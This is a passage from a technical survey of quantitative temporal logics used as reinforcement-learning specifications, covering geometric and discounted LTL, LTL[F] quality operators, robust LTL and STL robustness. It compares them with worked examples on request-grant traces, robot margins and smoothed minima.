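The memory is a specification MDP, a small machine that reads the trace and ends in either an accepting or a rejecting state. Some of its transitions are random because windows close at random. The machine for an atom p reads one step and accepts if p holds there, and otherwise rejects. Negating a formula swaps the accepting and rejecting states. For a conjunction, two machines run side by side with independent random transitions. The combined machine rejects as soon as either part rejects and accepts once both have accepted.

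F_μ φ and G_μ φ are built around the machine for φ. After each step, what happens next depends on the state of that inner machine:

| Inner machine for φ | F_μ φ | G_μ φ |
|---|---|---|
| has accepted | accept | accept with probability μ, otherwise restart φ |
| has rejected | reject with probability μ, otherwise restart φ | reject |
| is still running | reject with probability μ, otherwise continue | accept with probability μ, otherwise continue |

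For F_μ p, the inner machine rejects at every step without p, and the window stays open through each of those steps with probability 1 − μ. If p first holds at step n, the formula therefore has probability (1 − μ)^n. For G_μ p, the machine rejects only if the window is still open when p first fails. If p first fails at step n, the formula has probability 1 − (1 − μ)^n. If p never fails, the probability is 1, because the window is certain to close eventually.

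As with a reward machine, the agent then acts in the product of the environment and the specification MDP. Accepting and rejecting states end the run, and an accepting state gives a reward of 1, so a policy's expected reward is its probability of satisfying the formula.

A constant closing probability keeps the product small. An open window is as likely to close at step 50 as at step 1, so the machine does not need to count steps. Littman and colleagues note that the extra states represent events, not the passage of time.

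The paper's example is a grid of 25 coloured cells and the formula (¬blue U_μ red) ∧ F_μ(red ∧ F_μ green). The agent has to reach a red cell without entering a blue one, and then go to a green cell. Each move has a 0.02 chance of going in one of the other three directions. The product has 98 states, about four times as many as the grid. In one layout, blue cells form a partial wall between red and green. The optimal path goes around the wall to reach red and then through it to green, because the ban on blue ends at red. The example illustrates the construction but does not test it, since the paper has only two small hand-made grids and no comparison with another method.

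Brown University's *Understanding Language about Sequences of Actions* describes a 2018 system that translates natural-language commands into "a recently introduced probabilistic variant" of LTL. This is probably geometric LTL, since Littman is at Brown. The system worked in two simulated domains and on a physical robot, but translating commands into formulas of an unfamiliar shape remained an open problem.

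### An agent that can see its windows close

An agent in the product can tell which windows have closed, because the state of the machine records this, but the trace does not. For example, in an environment where p holds only in a state where q fails, no trace satisfies the Boolean formula F p ∧ G q. Suppose the agent can move to that state at any time. If it moves so that p first holds at step n, the trace scores (1 − μ)^n · (1 − (1 − μ)^n) on F_μ p ∧ G_μ q, which is never more than 0.25.

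In the product, though, the agent can wait until the window of G has closed before going to p. At μ = 0.1 this succeeds with probability at least 0.43 (own arithmetic). To follow that policy in the real environment, the agent has to draw the random windows itself, and the 0.43 holds only if the evaluator uses the same draws. With fresh draws, the probability falls back to at most 0.25. A designer who trains in the product and evaluates traces afterwards may therefore see a lower success rate in evaluation than in training.

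### Comparison with discounted LTL

When μ = 1 − λ, discounted LTL and geometric LTL give the same number for a single F or G applied to a proposition. The number is a degree of satisfaction in discounted LTL and a probability of success in geometric LTL, but the same policies maximise its average in both.

Conjunctions separate them. Discounted LTL takes the minimum of the two values, while geometric LTL multiplies them, because each operator has its own independent window. For F p ∧ G q at μ = 0.1, the two traces from the earlier table get these scores (own arithmetic):

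| Trace | F p | G q | Geometric LTL (product) | Discounted LTL (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOW-SAFE (p at 20, q always) | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| FAST-UNSAFE (p at 5, q fails at 10) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

Both logics score the violating trace higher. The product lowers FAST-UNSAFE's score for its wait as well as its later failure, but this only narrows the gap. Longer windows reverse the order because they reduce the penalty for a 20-step wait and increase the penalty for a failure at step 10. SLOW-SAFE scores higher once μ is below about 0.055 with the product or 0.047 with the minimum (own calculation).

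Multiplying the values gives geometric LTL an advantage when a task has several goals. Under F p ∧ F q with q reached at step 20, discounted LTL gives 0.12 whether the agent reaches p at step 5 or at step 15, since only the worse value counts. Geometric LTL gives 0.07 and 0.03, so the agent still has a reason to reach p sooner. However, repeating a requirement can lower the value in the 2017 construction, where F p ∧ F p has two windows and a value of 0.59 becomes 0.35 (own arithmetic). Repetition changes nothing in LTL or discounted LTL.

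### What nested operators mean

Alur and colleagues object that geometric LTL "has unclear semantics for nesting operators", but they give no example. The request formula G(req → F grant) is one.

Suppose both operators have μ = 0.1 and a request arrives at step 0. At each step without a grant, the window of F closes with probability 0.1, in which case the inner task fails and G rejects. If the window of F stays open, the window of G may still close, also with probability 0.1, which the tables count as success. So each step of waiting leads to failure with probability 0.1, to success with probability 0.09, and to another step of waiting with probability 0.81.

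If no grant ever comes, the outcome depends on which of the two windows expires first, and the server succeeds with probability 0.09/0.19, or 0.47. A grant after d steps adds 0.53 × 0.81^d, which is large at d = 1, where PROMPT scores 0.90, but almost nothing at d = 20. LATE scores 0.48 and DROPPED 0.47, so a server that is already 20 steps behind gains almost nothing by answering. Making both windows longer barely helps DROPPED, whose score of (1 − μ)/(2 − μ) rises only towards one half as μ shrinks (own arithmetic).

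The rule is defensible on its own, since Littman and colleagues explain G_μ φ as the absence of any observed failure of φ during the window, and a pending request is not yet a failure. But under the F inside the same formula, a grant that has not come in time counts as a failure, and the two conventions conflict when one operator contains the other.

The reverse nesting, F G, penalises perfect behaviour. Littman and colleagues write the task of swinging up a pendulum and keeping it there as F G up. Even if the pendulum is up at every step, G accepts only when its window closes, and the run fails if the window of F closes first. This run therefore scores 1/(2 − μ), or 0.53 at μ = 0.1 (own arithmetic), whereas discounted LTL gives it 1.

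Restarting the inner task only after it finishes causes another problem. In G(safe ∧ F goal), the machine checks safe only at the first step of each pass and then waits for goal. If safe fails during the wait, the machine does not detect it, because the part that tracks safe has already accepted. If goal holds from step 3 onwards and μ = 0.1, the trace scores 0.75 whether or not safe fails at step 1 (own arithmetic), although that failure violates the formula in LTL.

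The logic allows operators to have different windows, which can avoid much of the trouble with the request formula. With μ = 0.001 for G and 0.1 for F, DROPPED falls to 0.01, LATE-DROPPED to 0.04 and LATE to 0.13, while PROMPT stays at 0.90 (own arithmetic). However, the window of G then lasts a thousand steps on average, so learning requires much longer runs.

Six years after the original proposal, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, gave the logic a formal semantics for nested operators. They translate each formula into ordinary LTL with extra propositions, one for each window, which become true at random when that window closes. G_μ φ turns into "φ holds at every step up to and including the one where the window closes". Here φ keeps its own full meaning at each of those steps, so a closing outer window does not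 excuse a request that is still pending. F G up gets 1 if the pendulum never falls, and G(safe ∧ F goal) drops from 0.73 to 0.07 if safe fails at step 1 (own arithmetic). The request traces show the difference at μ = 0.1 (own arithmetic):

| Trace | Transition tables, 2017 | LTL translation, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPT (request at 0, grant at 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LATE (request at 0, grant at 20) | 0.48 | 0.12 |
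| IDLE (no request) | 1 | 1 |
| DROPPED (request at 0, no grant) | 0.47 | 0 |
| LATE-DROPPED (request at 30, no grant) | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The 2023 scores match those of strictly discounted LTL on all five traces. A single request at step i with a wait of d steps gets 1 − λ^i(1 − λ^d) in both logics. The scores can differ when there are several requests. With requests at steps 0 and 10 and a wait of five steps for each, discounted LTL gives the lower of the two requests' scores, 0.59, while geometric LTL penalizes both waits and gives 0.51 (own arithmetic).

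Yang and colleagues also prove that the 2023 version is PAC learnable. If all the windows in a formula close at the same step, nothing after that step can affect the result. The probability that this has not happened within H steps therefore limits how much later steps can matter. The H needed for a given tolerance grows quickly with the number of temporal operators. For a tolerance of 0.01 at μ = 0.1, it is 44 steps with one operator, 459 with two and 4,603 with three (own arithmetic). For discounted LTL at λ = 0.9, the corresponding horizon is 44 steps however many operators the formula has (own arithmetic). These are upper bounds, and many formulas probably need far fewer steps.

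## LTL with quality operators chosen by the designer

Discounted and geometric LTL grade a trace only by when things happen. A designer may care about other differences, such as whether a grant lasts long enough or whether a vending machine stocks both coffee and tea. Almagor and colleagues call this propositional quality, and they call what discounting measures temporal quality. To express propositional quality, their logic LTL[F] lets the designer add new connectives to LTL.

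The F in LTL[F] is a set of functions, not the operator "eventually". Each function takes one or more numbers between 0 and 1 and returns another number in that range. If f is in the set and φ1, …, φk are formulas, then f(φ1, …, φk) is also a formula, and its value is f applied to their values. X and U are evaluated with min and max, as in LTL, without discounting. If the set contains only "not", "and" and "or", the logic is ordinary LTL.

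Two functions appear in most of the examples:

- Scaling, ▽_λ φ, multiplies the value of φ by λ.
- The weighted average, φ ⊕_λ ψ, is λ times the value of φ plus 1 − λ times the value of ψ.

If two servers do the same job and φ1 describes the one that is twice as fast, φ1 ⊕_2/3 φ2 gives its quality twice the weight. A quality operator can also be a much less regular function than a weighted average. One of the paper's examples is the temperature of a server room as a function of the heat from each machine.

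Scaling lowers the value of success and leaves failure at 0. Almagor and colleagues also define a "necessity" operator, λx + (1 − λ), which leaves success at 1 and raises the value of failure. They use it for a vending machine that must always have coffee or tea and should preferably have both. With λ = 3/4 on the preference, the machine scores 1 if it always has both, 1/4 if it sometimes has only one, and 0 if it ever has neither. The machine should also always have coins for change. This requirement gets λ = 1/8, so running out of coins lowers the value only to 7/8. Joining the two requirements with "and" takes the minimum of their values, so a machine that has run out of tea stays at 1/4 if it also runs out of coins (own arithmetic).

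### The grant formula and its weights

The formula G(req → (grant ⊕_3/4 X grant)) specifies that a scheduler should answer each request immediately and keep the grant for two steps. At a step without a request, the implication has value 1. At a step with a request, its value is 3/4 for a grant at that step plus 1/4 for a grant at the next. A grant at both steps scores 1, a grant only at the first scores 3/4, a grant only at the second scores 1/4, and no grant at either scores 0.

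G takes the lowest of these values over the trace, so one short grant among a thousand full ones lowers the score to 3/4. The scheduler can then shorten all the others without lowering the score further. PROMPT scores 1/4 because its grant comes one step after the request. LATE scores 0, the same as DROPPED, because the formula looks only one step ahead.

The exact weights matter when outcomes are random, but if the scheduler can choose its trace with certainty, only the order in which they rank the traces matters. Suppose each run has one request, and the scheduler can either give a one-step grant immediately or try to reserve two steps. The reservation succeeds with probability 0.6, and if it fails, the scheduler gives a one-step grant a step late. With a weight of 3/4, the immediate grant scores 0.75 and the attempt averages 0.70. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*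 (Almagor and Kupferman, 2016) uses a weight of 2/3 in the same formula. The immediate grant then scores 0.67 and the attempt averages 0.73, so the scheduler should try to reserve two steps (own arithmetic).

Almagor and colleagues show how to measure the difference between two such formulas. The value of φ1 minus the value of φ2 on a trace is twice the value of φ1 ⊕_1/2 ¬φ2, minus 1, so an algorithm that finds the highest value of one formula can also find the largest difference between two. The two versions of the grant formula never differ by more than 1/12 (own arithmetic), which is enough to reverse the scheduler's choice. A designer is unlikely to have an opinion that precise. The paper mentions an earlier method that derives scaling factors from sample traces that already have scores, but the difficulty is then in scoring the samples.

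### Scoring a trace without requests

Scaling also lets a designer lower the score of vacuous satisfaction. Almagor and colleagues use this formula:

G(req → F(grant ⊕_1/2 X grant)) ∧ ¬(▽_3/4 G ¬req)

The left part requires every request to be granted eventually, with value 1 if the grant lasts two steps and 1/2 if it lasts one. In the right part, G ¬req has value 1 if no request ever comes and 0 otherwise. Scaling turns the 1 into 3/4, and negation turns that into 1/4. A trace without requests therefore scores min(1, 1/4) = 1/4. If the trace contains any request, the right part has value 1 and doesn't affect the score.

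The paper also gives a shorter formula for the same purpose, G((▽_1/3 ¬req) ∨ F grant). It rewrites the implication as "no request, or eventually a grant" and scales down the value of the first option. The table compares the three formulas on the request traces, whose grants all last one step. The values are this report's own calculations.

| Trace | G(req → (grant ⊕_3/4 X grant)) | G(req → F(grant ⊕_1/2 X grant)) ∧ ¬(▽_3/4 G ¬req) | G((▽_1/3 ¬req) ∨ F grant) |
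|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| LATE | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| IDLE | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| DROPPED | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LATE-DROPPED | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PROMPT and IDLE tie in the last column. After its grant at step 1, PROMPT has no more requests or grants, so every later step has value 1/3. The formula gives 1 only to traces with infinitely many grants. Almagor and colleagues describe 1/3 as the value of traces that satisfy the specification only because requests eventually stop, which includes the trace of a server that answered every request it received.

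The formula with ¬(▽_3/4 G ¬req) passes the ranking test, because it separates IDLE from the traces with an answered request and gives 0 to every trace that violates G(req → F grant). It also removes the incentive to close the intake in the earlier example, where a server can grant its one request in 90% of runs. With two-step grants, that server averages 0.9 if it stays open and 0.25 if it closes. If the connection worked in fewer than 25% of runs, however, closing would again score higher (own arithmetic), and a server that can trigger a request itself avoids the penalty altogether by doing so. The formula also gives 1/4 to a server that kept its intake open but happened to receive no requests.

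PROMPT and LATE still tie, because F has no discount here. Almagor and colleagues show that a designer can add scaling to discounted LTL without making model checking harder, whereas adding averages makes model checking undecidable.

The same score can mean different things in different formulas. In another of the paper's examples, the scheduler should use grants sparingly. An immediate one-step grant scores 1, a one-step grant that comes a step late scores 7/8, and a two-step grant scores 3/4. A request that gets no grant still scores 1/4, as credit for not wasting any. So 1/4 can mean that there were no requests or that the scheduler ignored one, depending on the formula.

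### Why a formula has finitely many values

The size |φ| of a formula φ is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, so each occurrence of a proposition, function or temporal operator counts once. Almagor and colleagues prove by induction on the structure of φ that it takes at most 2^|φ| different values over all possible traces.

- "True", "false" and a proposition p have size 1 and at most two values.
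- X φ has the same values as φ.
- The value of f(ψ1, …, ψk) depends only on its inputs. If each ψi has at most 2^|ψi| values, there are at most 2^(|ψ1| + … + |ψk|) combinations of inputs, which is 2^(|φ| − 1).
- ψ1 U ψ2 uses only maxima and minima, which always return one of the numbers they receive. Its values are therefore all values of ψ1 or of ψ2, and there are at most 2^|ψ1| + 2^|ψ2| of these. Since both sizes are at least 1, this is at most 2^(|ψ1| + |ψ2|), or 2^(|φ| − 1).

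Until ranges over infinitely many positions in a trace, but in LTL[F] it only takes values that its subformulas can take, so each formula has finitely many possible values. Discounted until can take infinitely many, because it multiplies by a different factor at each step. For example, F_0.9 p has a different value for every delay before p holds, so no LTL[F] formula can reproduce it. Having finitely many values also guarantees that every LTL[F] formula has a best and a worst trace, whereas in discounted LTL, traces can approach a value that none of them reaches.

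The bound is usually loose. With G written out as ¬(true U ¬…), the grant formula has size 10, so the bound is 1,024, but the formula has only four values (own arithmetic). The number of values can still grow exponentially, as in p1 ⊕_1/2 (p2 ⊕_1/2 (p3 ⊕_1/2 …)), where the propositions have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the last proposition is false, each choice of which others are true gives a different value, so eleven propositions give more than a thousand values.

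### Each set of values is an LTL formula

For any LTL[F] formula φ and any set P of values, there is an ordinary LTL formula that is true of exactly those traces on which φ has a value in P. Almagor and colleagues prove this by translating one connective at a time. For f(ψ1, …, ψk), the translation is a disjunction over all combinations of input values that f maps into P. For until, they use the fact that ψ1 U ψ2 has a value of at least c exactly when ψ1 stays at or above c until ψ2 reaches c or more, which is an until between two Boolean conditions. The value is exactly c when it is at least c and not more than c.

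For the grant formula, the translation comes down to three LTL formulas (own derivation):

| Value | Equivalent LTL formula |
|---|---|
| at least 1/4 | G(req → (grant ∨ X grant)) |
| at least 3/4 | G(req → grant) |
| 1 | G(req → (grant ∧ X grant)) |

Each formula implies the one above it, so together they sort all traces into four classes. Two traces in the same class tie, no matter how else they differ. This also changes what it means to maximise the average score, which equals

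1/4 · Pr[G(req → (grant ∨ X grant))] + 1/2 · Pr[G(req → grant)] + 1/4 · Pr[G(req → (grant ∧ X grant))].

An agent that maximises this is maximising a weighted sum of ordinary satisfaction probabilities, where the designer supplies the Boolean requirements and their weights. Every LTL formula is also an LTL[F] formula, so learning is no easier than for LTL, and the impossibility result for PAC learning carries over.

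LTL[F] does not ensure that the designer's weights are sensible. If they average a hard requirement and a preference with weights 1/4 and 3/4, a trace that meets only the preference scores three times as much as one that meets only the requirement.

The LTL translation can be exponentially longer than the original formula, so Almagor and colleagues instead build an automaton whose states assign a value to every subformula. On each transition, the value of ψ1 U ψ2 must equal the larger of two numbers, namely ψ2's current value and the smaller of ψ1's current value and the until's value at the next step. This rule alone would allow F p to have value 1 at every step even if p never holds, because each 1 is justified by the next. The automaton therefore also requires the until's value to equal ψ2's current value infinitely often, which rules out this assignment.

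The automaton has at most 2^(|φ|²) states, and the choice of initial states determines which values it accepts. Finding the value of a system's worst path takes polynomial memory, as in LTL, provided the functions are not harder to compute. Synthesis, which means constructing a system that scores as high as possible against every sequence of inputs, is 2EXPTIME-complete, also as in LTL, so its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

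### Guaranteed, almost-sure and expected quality

A system that receives inputs from outside can produce many traces, so its score depends on how the designer combines the values of those traces. Almagor and Kupferman distinguish three approaches. The worst-case value is the lowest value of any trace the system can produce. The almost-sure value is the highest value that the system reaches or exceeds with probability 1. The expected value is the average value of the traces when the inputs are random.

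In one of their examples, the scheduler has the grant formula with weight 2/3 and a condition that it must never grant in two successive steps if requests eventually stop for good. Because it cannot know whether they will stop, in the worst case it has to avoid successive grants altogether. This limits its value to 2/3, and back-to-back requests lower the limit to 1/3 (own arithmetic). If a request instead arrives with some fixed positive probability at every step, requests stop for good with probability 0. A scheduler that always gives two-step grants then has an almost-sure value and an expected value of 1, although its worst-case value is 0.

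Their other example distinguishes the expected value from the other two. A controller has to replace a battery during a run of k steps. Each step has a station with probability p, and the controller can replace the battery only at a station. Replacing it at step t gives the value t/k, because an early replacement wastes charge. If there are stations and the controller uses none of them, the value is 0. If there are no stations, the formula is again satisfied vacuously and the value is 1.

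A controller that uses the first station it meets guarantees a score of 1/k, while any controller that lets a station pass may meet no other and score 0. But using the first station scores poorly on average in long runs, because that station appears after about 1/p steps regardless of the run's length. Almagor and Kupferman show that waiting until step k/2 and then using the next station gives an expected score that tends to 1/2 as k grows, for any fixed p between 0 and 1. The table gives figures for k = 100 and p = 0.1 (own arithmetic).

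| Controller replaces the battery | Guaranteed value | Expected value | Chance of scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the first station | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| at the first station after step 50 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.5% |
| at the first station after step 77 | 0 | 0.77 | 9% |
| only at step 100 | 0 | 0.10 | 90% |

The paper's formula for the first row gives an expected value of 0.01 instead of 0.10, apparently because it assigns every replacement a value of 1/k. Both formulas tend to 0 for long runs, so the comparison still holds. Among controllers that wait for a fixed number of steps, waiting 77 steps is best here. The almost-sure value equals the guaranteed value in every row because a run of 100 steps has finitely many possible station patterns, each with positive probability.

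The right measure depends on what the battery powers. The owner of a fleet of delivery vans would probably accept the 9% chance of a breakdown, but the owner of an ambulance would not. Almagor and Kupferman also solve the combined problem of maximising the expected value subject to an almost-sure minimum.

Maximising the expected value is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it is no harder than Boolean synthesis. A finite-state system always attains the maximum, which is not guaranteed for discounted LTL with several discount factors. However, the algorithm needs the input distribution, so it does not apply to learning in an unknown environment.

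Almagor and Kupferman also consider assumptions about the environment, which bring back the problem of vacuity. A system can meet the requirement "if the assumption holds, do the task" by making the assumption fail. They therefore maximise the expected value over only the runs where the assumption holds, and suggest that a designer could also use quality operators to give a higher value to cooperation with the environment.

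### Extensions to several agents

*Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) adds quality operators to a logic about the strategies of several agents, and lets propositions take values between 0 and 1, for example to represent the height of a drone. Its formulas can express that the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, and can also measure how much an agent would gain by deviating from it. Each further nesting of strategy quantifiers adds an exponential to the complexity of model checking.

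More recent work keeps the weights but applies them differently. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (2024) uses LTL[F] to write contracts between agents and combines it with best-effort, or "good-enough", satisfaction. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) attaches weights to whole formulas rather than inside them. The designer gives each formula in a set of formulas of LTL over finite traces two values, one for guaranteeing it and one for observing it. Synthesis then maximises the guaranteed value, the observed value or a weighted sum of the two.

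### Robust LTL, a fixed scale of failures

LTL[F] requires the designer to choose numbers. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, wanted a graded logic that needs only an LTL formula from the designer. Their robust LTL has the same formulas as LTL but five truth values, each written as four binary digits. For G p, the digits record whether the trace satisfies G p, F G p, G F p and F p.

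| Value of G p | When the trace has this value |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p holds at every step |
| 0111 | p fails at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0011 | p holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | p holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p never holds |

Tabuada and Neider use five values because they want the value of G p to depend only on how often p holds and fails, not on the order, and to be expressible in LTL using G and F. Such formulas cannot distinguish one failure from a thousand, so only these five cases remain.

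Robust LTL was designed for specifications of the form G p → G q, where p is an assumption about the environment and q is a requirement on the system. In Boolean LTL, a single failure of p, such as one dip in the power supply, makes the implication true whatever the system does. In robust LTL, a small violation of the assumption excuses only a small violation of the requirement. An implication has the value 1111 if its right side has at least the value of its left side, and otherwise it has the value of the right side. If the power dips once, G p has the value 0111, so the implication has the value 1111 only if q also fails at most finitely often.

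If a formula contains no implication, the first digit is the Boolean verdict, so every satisfying trace scores 1111 and every violating trace scores less. This also holds for G(req → F grant), because req and F grant can each only be 0000 or 1111. Robust LTL therefore passes the ranking test for these formulas, but it gives all their satisfying traces the same score, including PROMPT, LATE and IDLE. DROPPED and LATE-DROPPED both score 0111, because the second digit is 0 only when there are infinitely many requests but finitely many grants. A server that ignores a million requests also scores 0111 if the requests then stop. FAST-UNSAFE scores 0111 if q recovers permanently after failing and 0001 if q never holds again (own derivation).

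Robust LTL fails the ranking test on G p → G q. If p fails once and q keeps failing and recovering forever, the trace satisfies the Boolean formula but scores 0011. If p always holds and q fails once, the trace violates the Boolean formula but gets the higher score 0111 (own derivation). This order fits the purpose of the logic, since in the first trace the system responds to a small violation of p with a larger violation of q.

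*Omega-Regular Robustness* (2025) builds on robust LTL and aims for finer distinctions. If p holds for some number of steps and then never again, robust LTL gives G p the same value whether that number is 3 or 10,000. The paper argues that the trace where p holds for 10,000 steps should count as more robust.

Tabuada and Neider also defend using the minimum for "and", a choice they say Almagor and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose p and q both fail at step 0 and hold at every later step. Then G p and G q both have the value 0111. Their conjunction also fails only at step 0, so it should have the value 0111 too. Any other standard conjunction, such as a product, gives some pairs of values a result lower than either value. This seems a good argument for degrees of failure, but it is weaker for a task with several goals, where only the worst one would count.

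Tabuada and Neider describe quality as the dual of robustness. Their five values grade how "always p" can fail. If 0000 is the only value that means false, the same values grade how "eventually p" can succeed: p can hold a few times, infinitely often, from some point onwards, or at every step. They leave open whether one logic can grade both successes and failures. Even on this dual scale, a single grant at step 1 would get the same value as a single grant at step 20, because the value depends on how often p holds and not on when.

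## Robustness, which grades by the margin of satisfaction

The logics so far start from propositions that are either true or false at each step. A robot that has to stay at least half a metre from an obstacle counts as "clear" at both 0.51 m and 5 m, and no discount factor or weight can recover that difference. Robustness uses the measurements themselves to give each run a signed number, positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the number indicates how far the measurements could shift before the verdict changed. Robust LTL, despite its similar name, grades how often a proposition fails.

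### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with predicates that compare a measured quantity with a threshold, such as "distance to the obstacle > 0.5 m". Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004 for monitoring physical systems. STL formulas are evaluated on signals, which record real-valued quantities over time, instead of traces. The temporal operators have time windows, so F_[0,10] φ means that φ holds at some point in the next ten time units, and G_[0,10] φ means that it holds throughout them.

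*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to visit regions A and B every three minutes over ten minutes. The formula is G_[0,7](F_[0,3] A ∧ F_[0,3] B). The outer window stops at 7 because the last inner window runs from minute 7 to minute 10.

If all windows are bounded, a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2021 that such formulas are the only ones that are PAC learnable without extra knowledge of the environment. But as with any deadline, an early visit within the window counts the same as a late one.

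### Computing the margin

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, defined robustness for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, added variants that measure distance in time as well as in space. The standard rules for STL are:

- A predicate f > c scores f − c at each moment, and f < c scores c − f.
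- ¬φ scores the negative of φ's score.
- The other operators keep the min-and-max rules of Boolean LTL, and the temporal ones apply them within their windows. "And" and "always" take the lowest score, and "or" and "eventually" the highest.

Unlike the values in the earlier logics, these scores have no upper or lower limit.

Suppose a robot has to come within 1 m of a goal during steps 0 to 5 and stay more than 0.5 m from an obstacle throughout. The formula is F_[0,5](goal distance < 1) ∧ G_[0,5](obstacle distance > 0.5). One run could look like this, with all distances in metres:

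| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Goal margin | −4.0 | −3.0 | −1.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Distance to obstacle | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Obstacle margin | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

"Eventually" takes the largest goal margin, 0.6 m at step 4. "Always" takes the smallest obstacle margin, 0.3 m at step 2. The conjunction takes the lower of the two, so the run scores 0.3 m. If each of the robot's positions were shifted by less than 0.3 m in any direction, the run would still satisfy the formula, because neither distance can change by more than the size of the shift.

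### Soundness

Fainekos and Pappas prove that a positive score implies satisfaction and a negative score implies violation. A score of 0 is inconclusive. A robot exactly 0.5 m from the obstacle has margin 0 whether the rule is "more than 0.5 m" or "at least 0.5 m", but it satisfies only the second rule.

They also prove that if another signal always differs from the original by less than the absolute value of the original's score, then both satisfy the specification or both violate it. Their motivating example is the rule that a signal which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. They plot two signals that obey this rule, but one barely does, and a little random noise makes it fail.

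The true distance from a signal to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict can be larger than the score. Take a signal that is always 0, and a formula that requires it at every moment to lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover −2 to 2, so the true distance is 2. The score is only 1, because it is the larger of the two predicates' margins and both are 1. If the two ranges are instead "at least 0" and "at most 0", no signal can violate the formula, yet the score is 0. For satisfying signals, the score is exact if the formula uses only "and" and "always" and applies negation only to predicates.

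Robustness is sound, so no violating run can score higher than a satisfying one, and it therefore passes the ranking test for single runs. On the seven traces from the start of the report, it adds nothing to the Boolean verdict because their propositions have no margins. If "true" counts as 1 and "false" as −1, PROMPT, LATE and IDLE all score 1 and DROPPED scores −1 (own derivation). Fainekos and Pappas deliberately leave out timing and measure only changes in the signal's value.

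With real-valued measurements, vacuous satisfaction also gets a grade, often a high one, because a signal scores higher the further it stays from the condition that requires a response. Under the rule about −10 and 10, a signal that stays at 0 never triggers the condition and scores 10, its distance from the trigger. A signal that drops to −12 and recovers to 13 in time scores at most 3 (own arithmetic).

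### Only one instant counts

In the worked run, the obstacle margin at step 2 alone determines the score. The robot could drive to the exact centre of the goal, or stay 0.8 m from the obstacle at every step, and still score 0.3. A learner can therefore raise its score only by improving the worst part of the run.

Researchers disagree about whether scoring a task by its worst-satisfied part is a defect. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, present it as an advantage, because the agent always works on the current bottleneck. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, regard it as an obstacle to learning, because the minimum hides progress on every other part. They also point out that "always" takes a minimum over time, so once the robot has entered a forbidden area, no later step can raise the score,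 and a reward based on changes in the score stops responding. Both descriptions are accurate, because concentrating on the bottleneck works unless the agent has to get better at something else before it can improve the worst part.

### Metres against seconds

Because robustness takes the minimum of the margins, the score depends on their units. Suppose the robot also has a time limit and finishes 20 seconds early. With distance in metres, the score is the obstacle margin, 0.3. If distance is in centimetres, that margin becomes 30, so the score is the time margin, 20.

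Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a robot whose position must exceed 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and whose battery must exceed 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. At position 6, the score is 1 for any battery level from 31 to 100. To fix this, they rescale every quantity to the same range, which amounts to dividing each margin by the width of its scale. The position margin becomes 0.1, and the battery margin sets the score whenever the battery level is below 40 (own arithmetic).

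Li and colleagues ran into the same problem on a physical robot. They warn that an agent may put all its effort into one subtask if that subtask's score changes on a different scale from the others. They normalised the scales by hand, which still requires someone to choose the ranges. Doubling the range assumed for the battery halves its margin, so the range acts as a weight, like those in LTL[F], but a less visible one.

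### Smoothed minima

Replacing the minimum with a smooth approximation makes every part of the run count a little. The usual choice is

min(a_1, …, a_m) ≈ −(1/β) · ln(e^(−βa_1) + … + e^(−βa_m)),

with the matching formula for the maximum. A large β makes the approximation closer. The smoothed function also has a gradient everywhere, so an optimiser can climb it. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used a smoothed score as a reward and reported much faster learning.

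Smoothing can introduce an error of up to ln(m)/β for each minimum or maximum over m values. The smoothed maximum is always too high, so an "eventually" formula can get a positive score even when it is violated. If a robot stays 1.1 m from the goal for six steps, its margin is −0.1 at each step, but with β = 10 the smoothed maximum is +0.08 (own arithmetic), even though the robot never reaches the goal. Mehdipour and colleagues therefore note that a smoothed score guarantees satisfaction only if it exceeds a threshold that depends on the error.

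### The arithmetic-geometric mean

Mehdipour and colleagues replace the minimum and maximum with averages and keep the sign correct by treating satisfaction and violation separately. They first rescale all signals to [−1, 1], and a predicate's score is half the difference between the signal and the threshold. They then combine the scores of the parts, η_1 to η_m, as follows.

- "And" and "always": if every part is positive, the score is the geometric mean of the numbers 1 + η_i, minus 1. Otherwise it is the sum of the negative parts divided by m.
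- "Or" and "eventually": if any part is positive, the score is the sum of the positive parts divided by m. Otherwise it is 1 minus the geometric mean of the numbers 1 − η_i.

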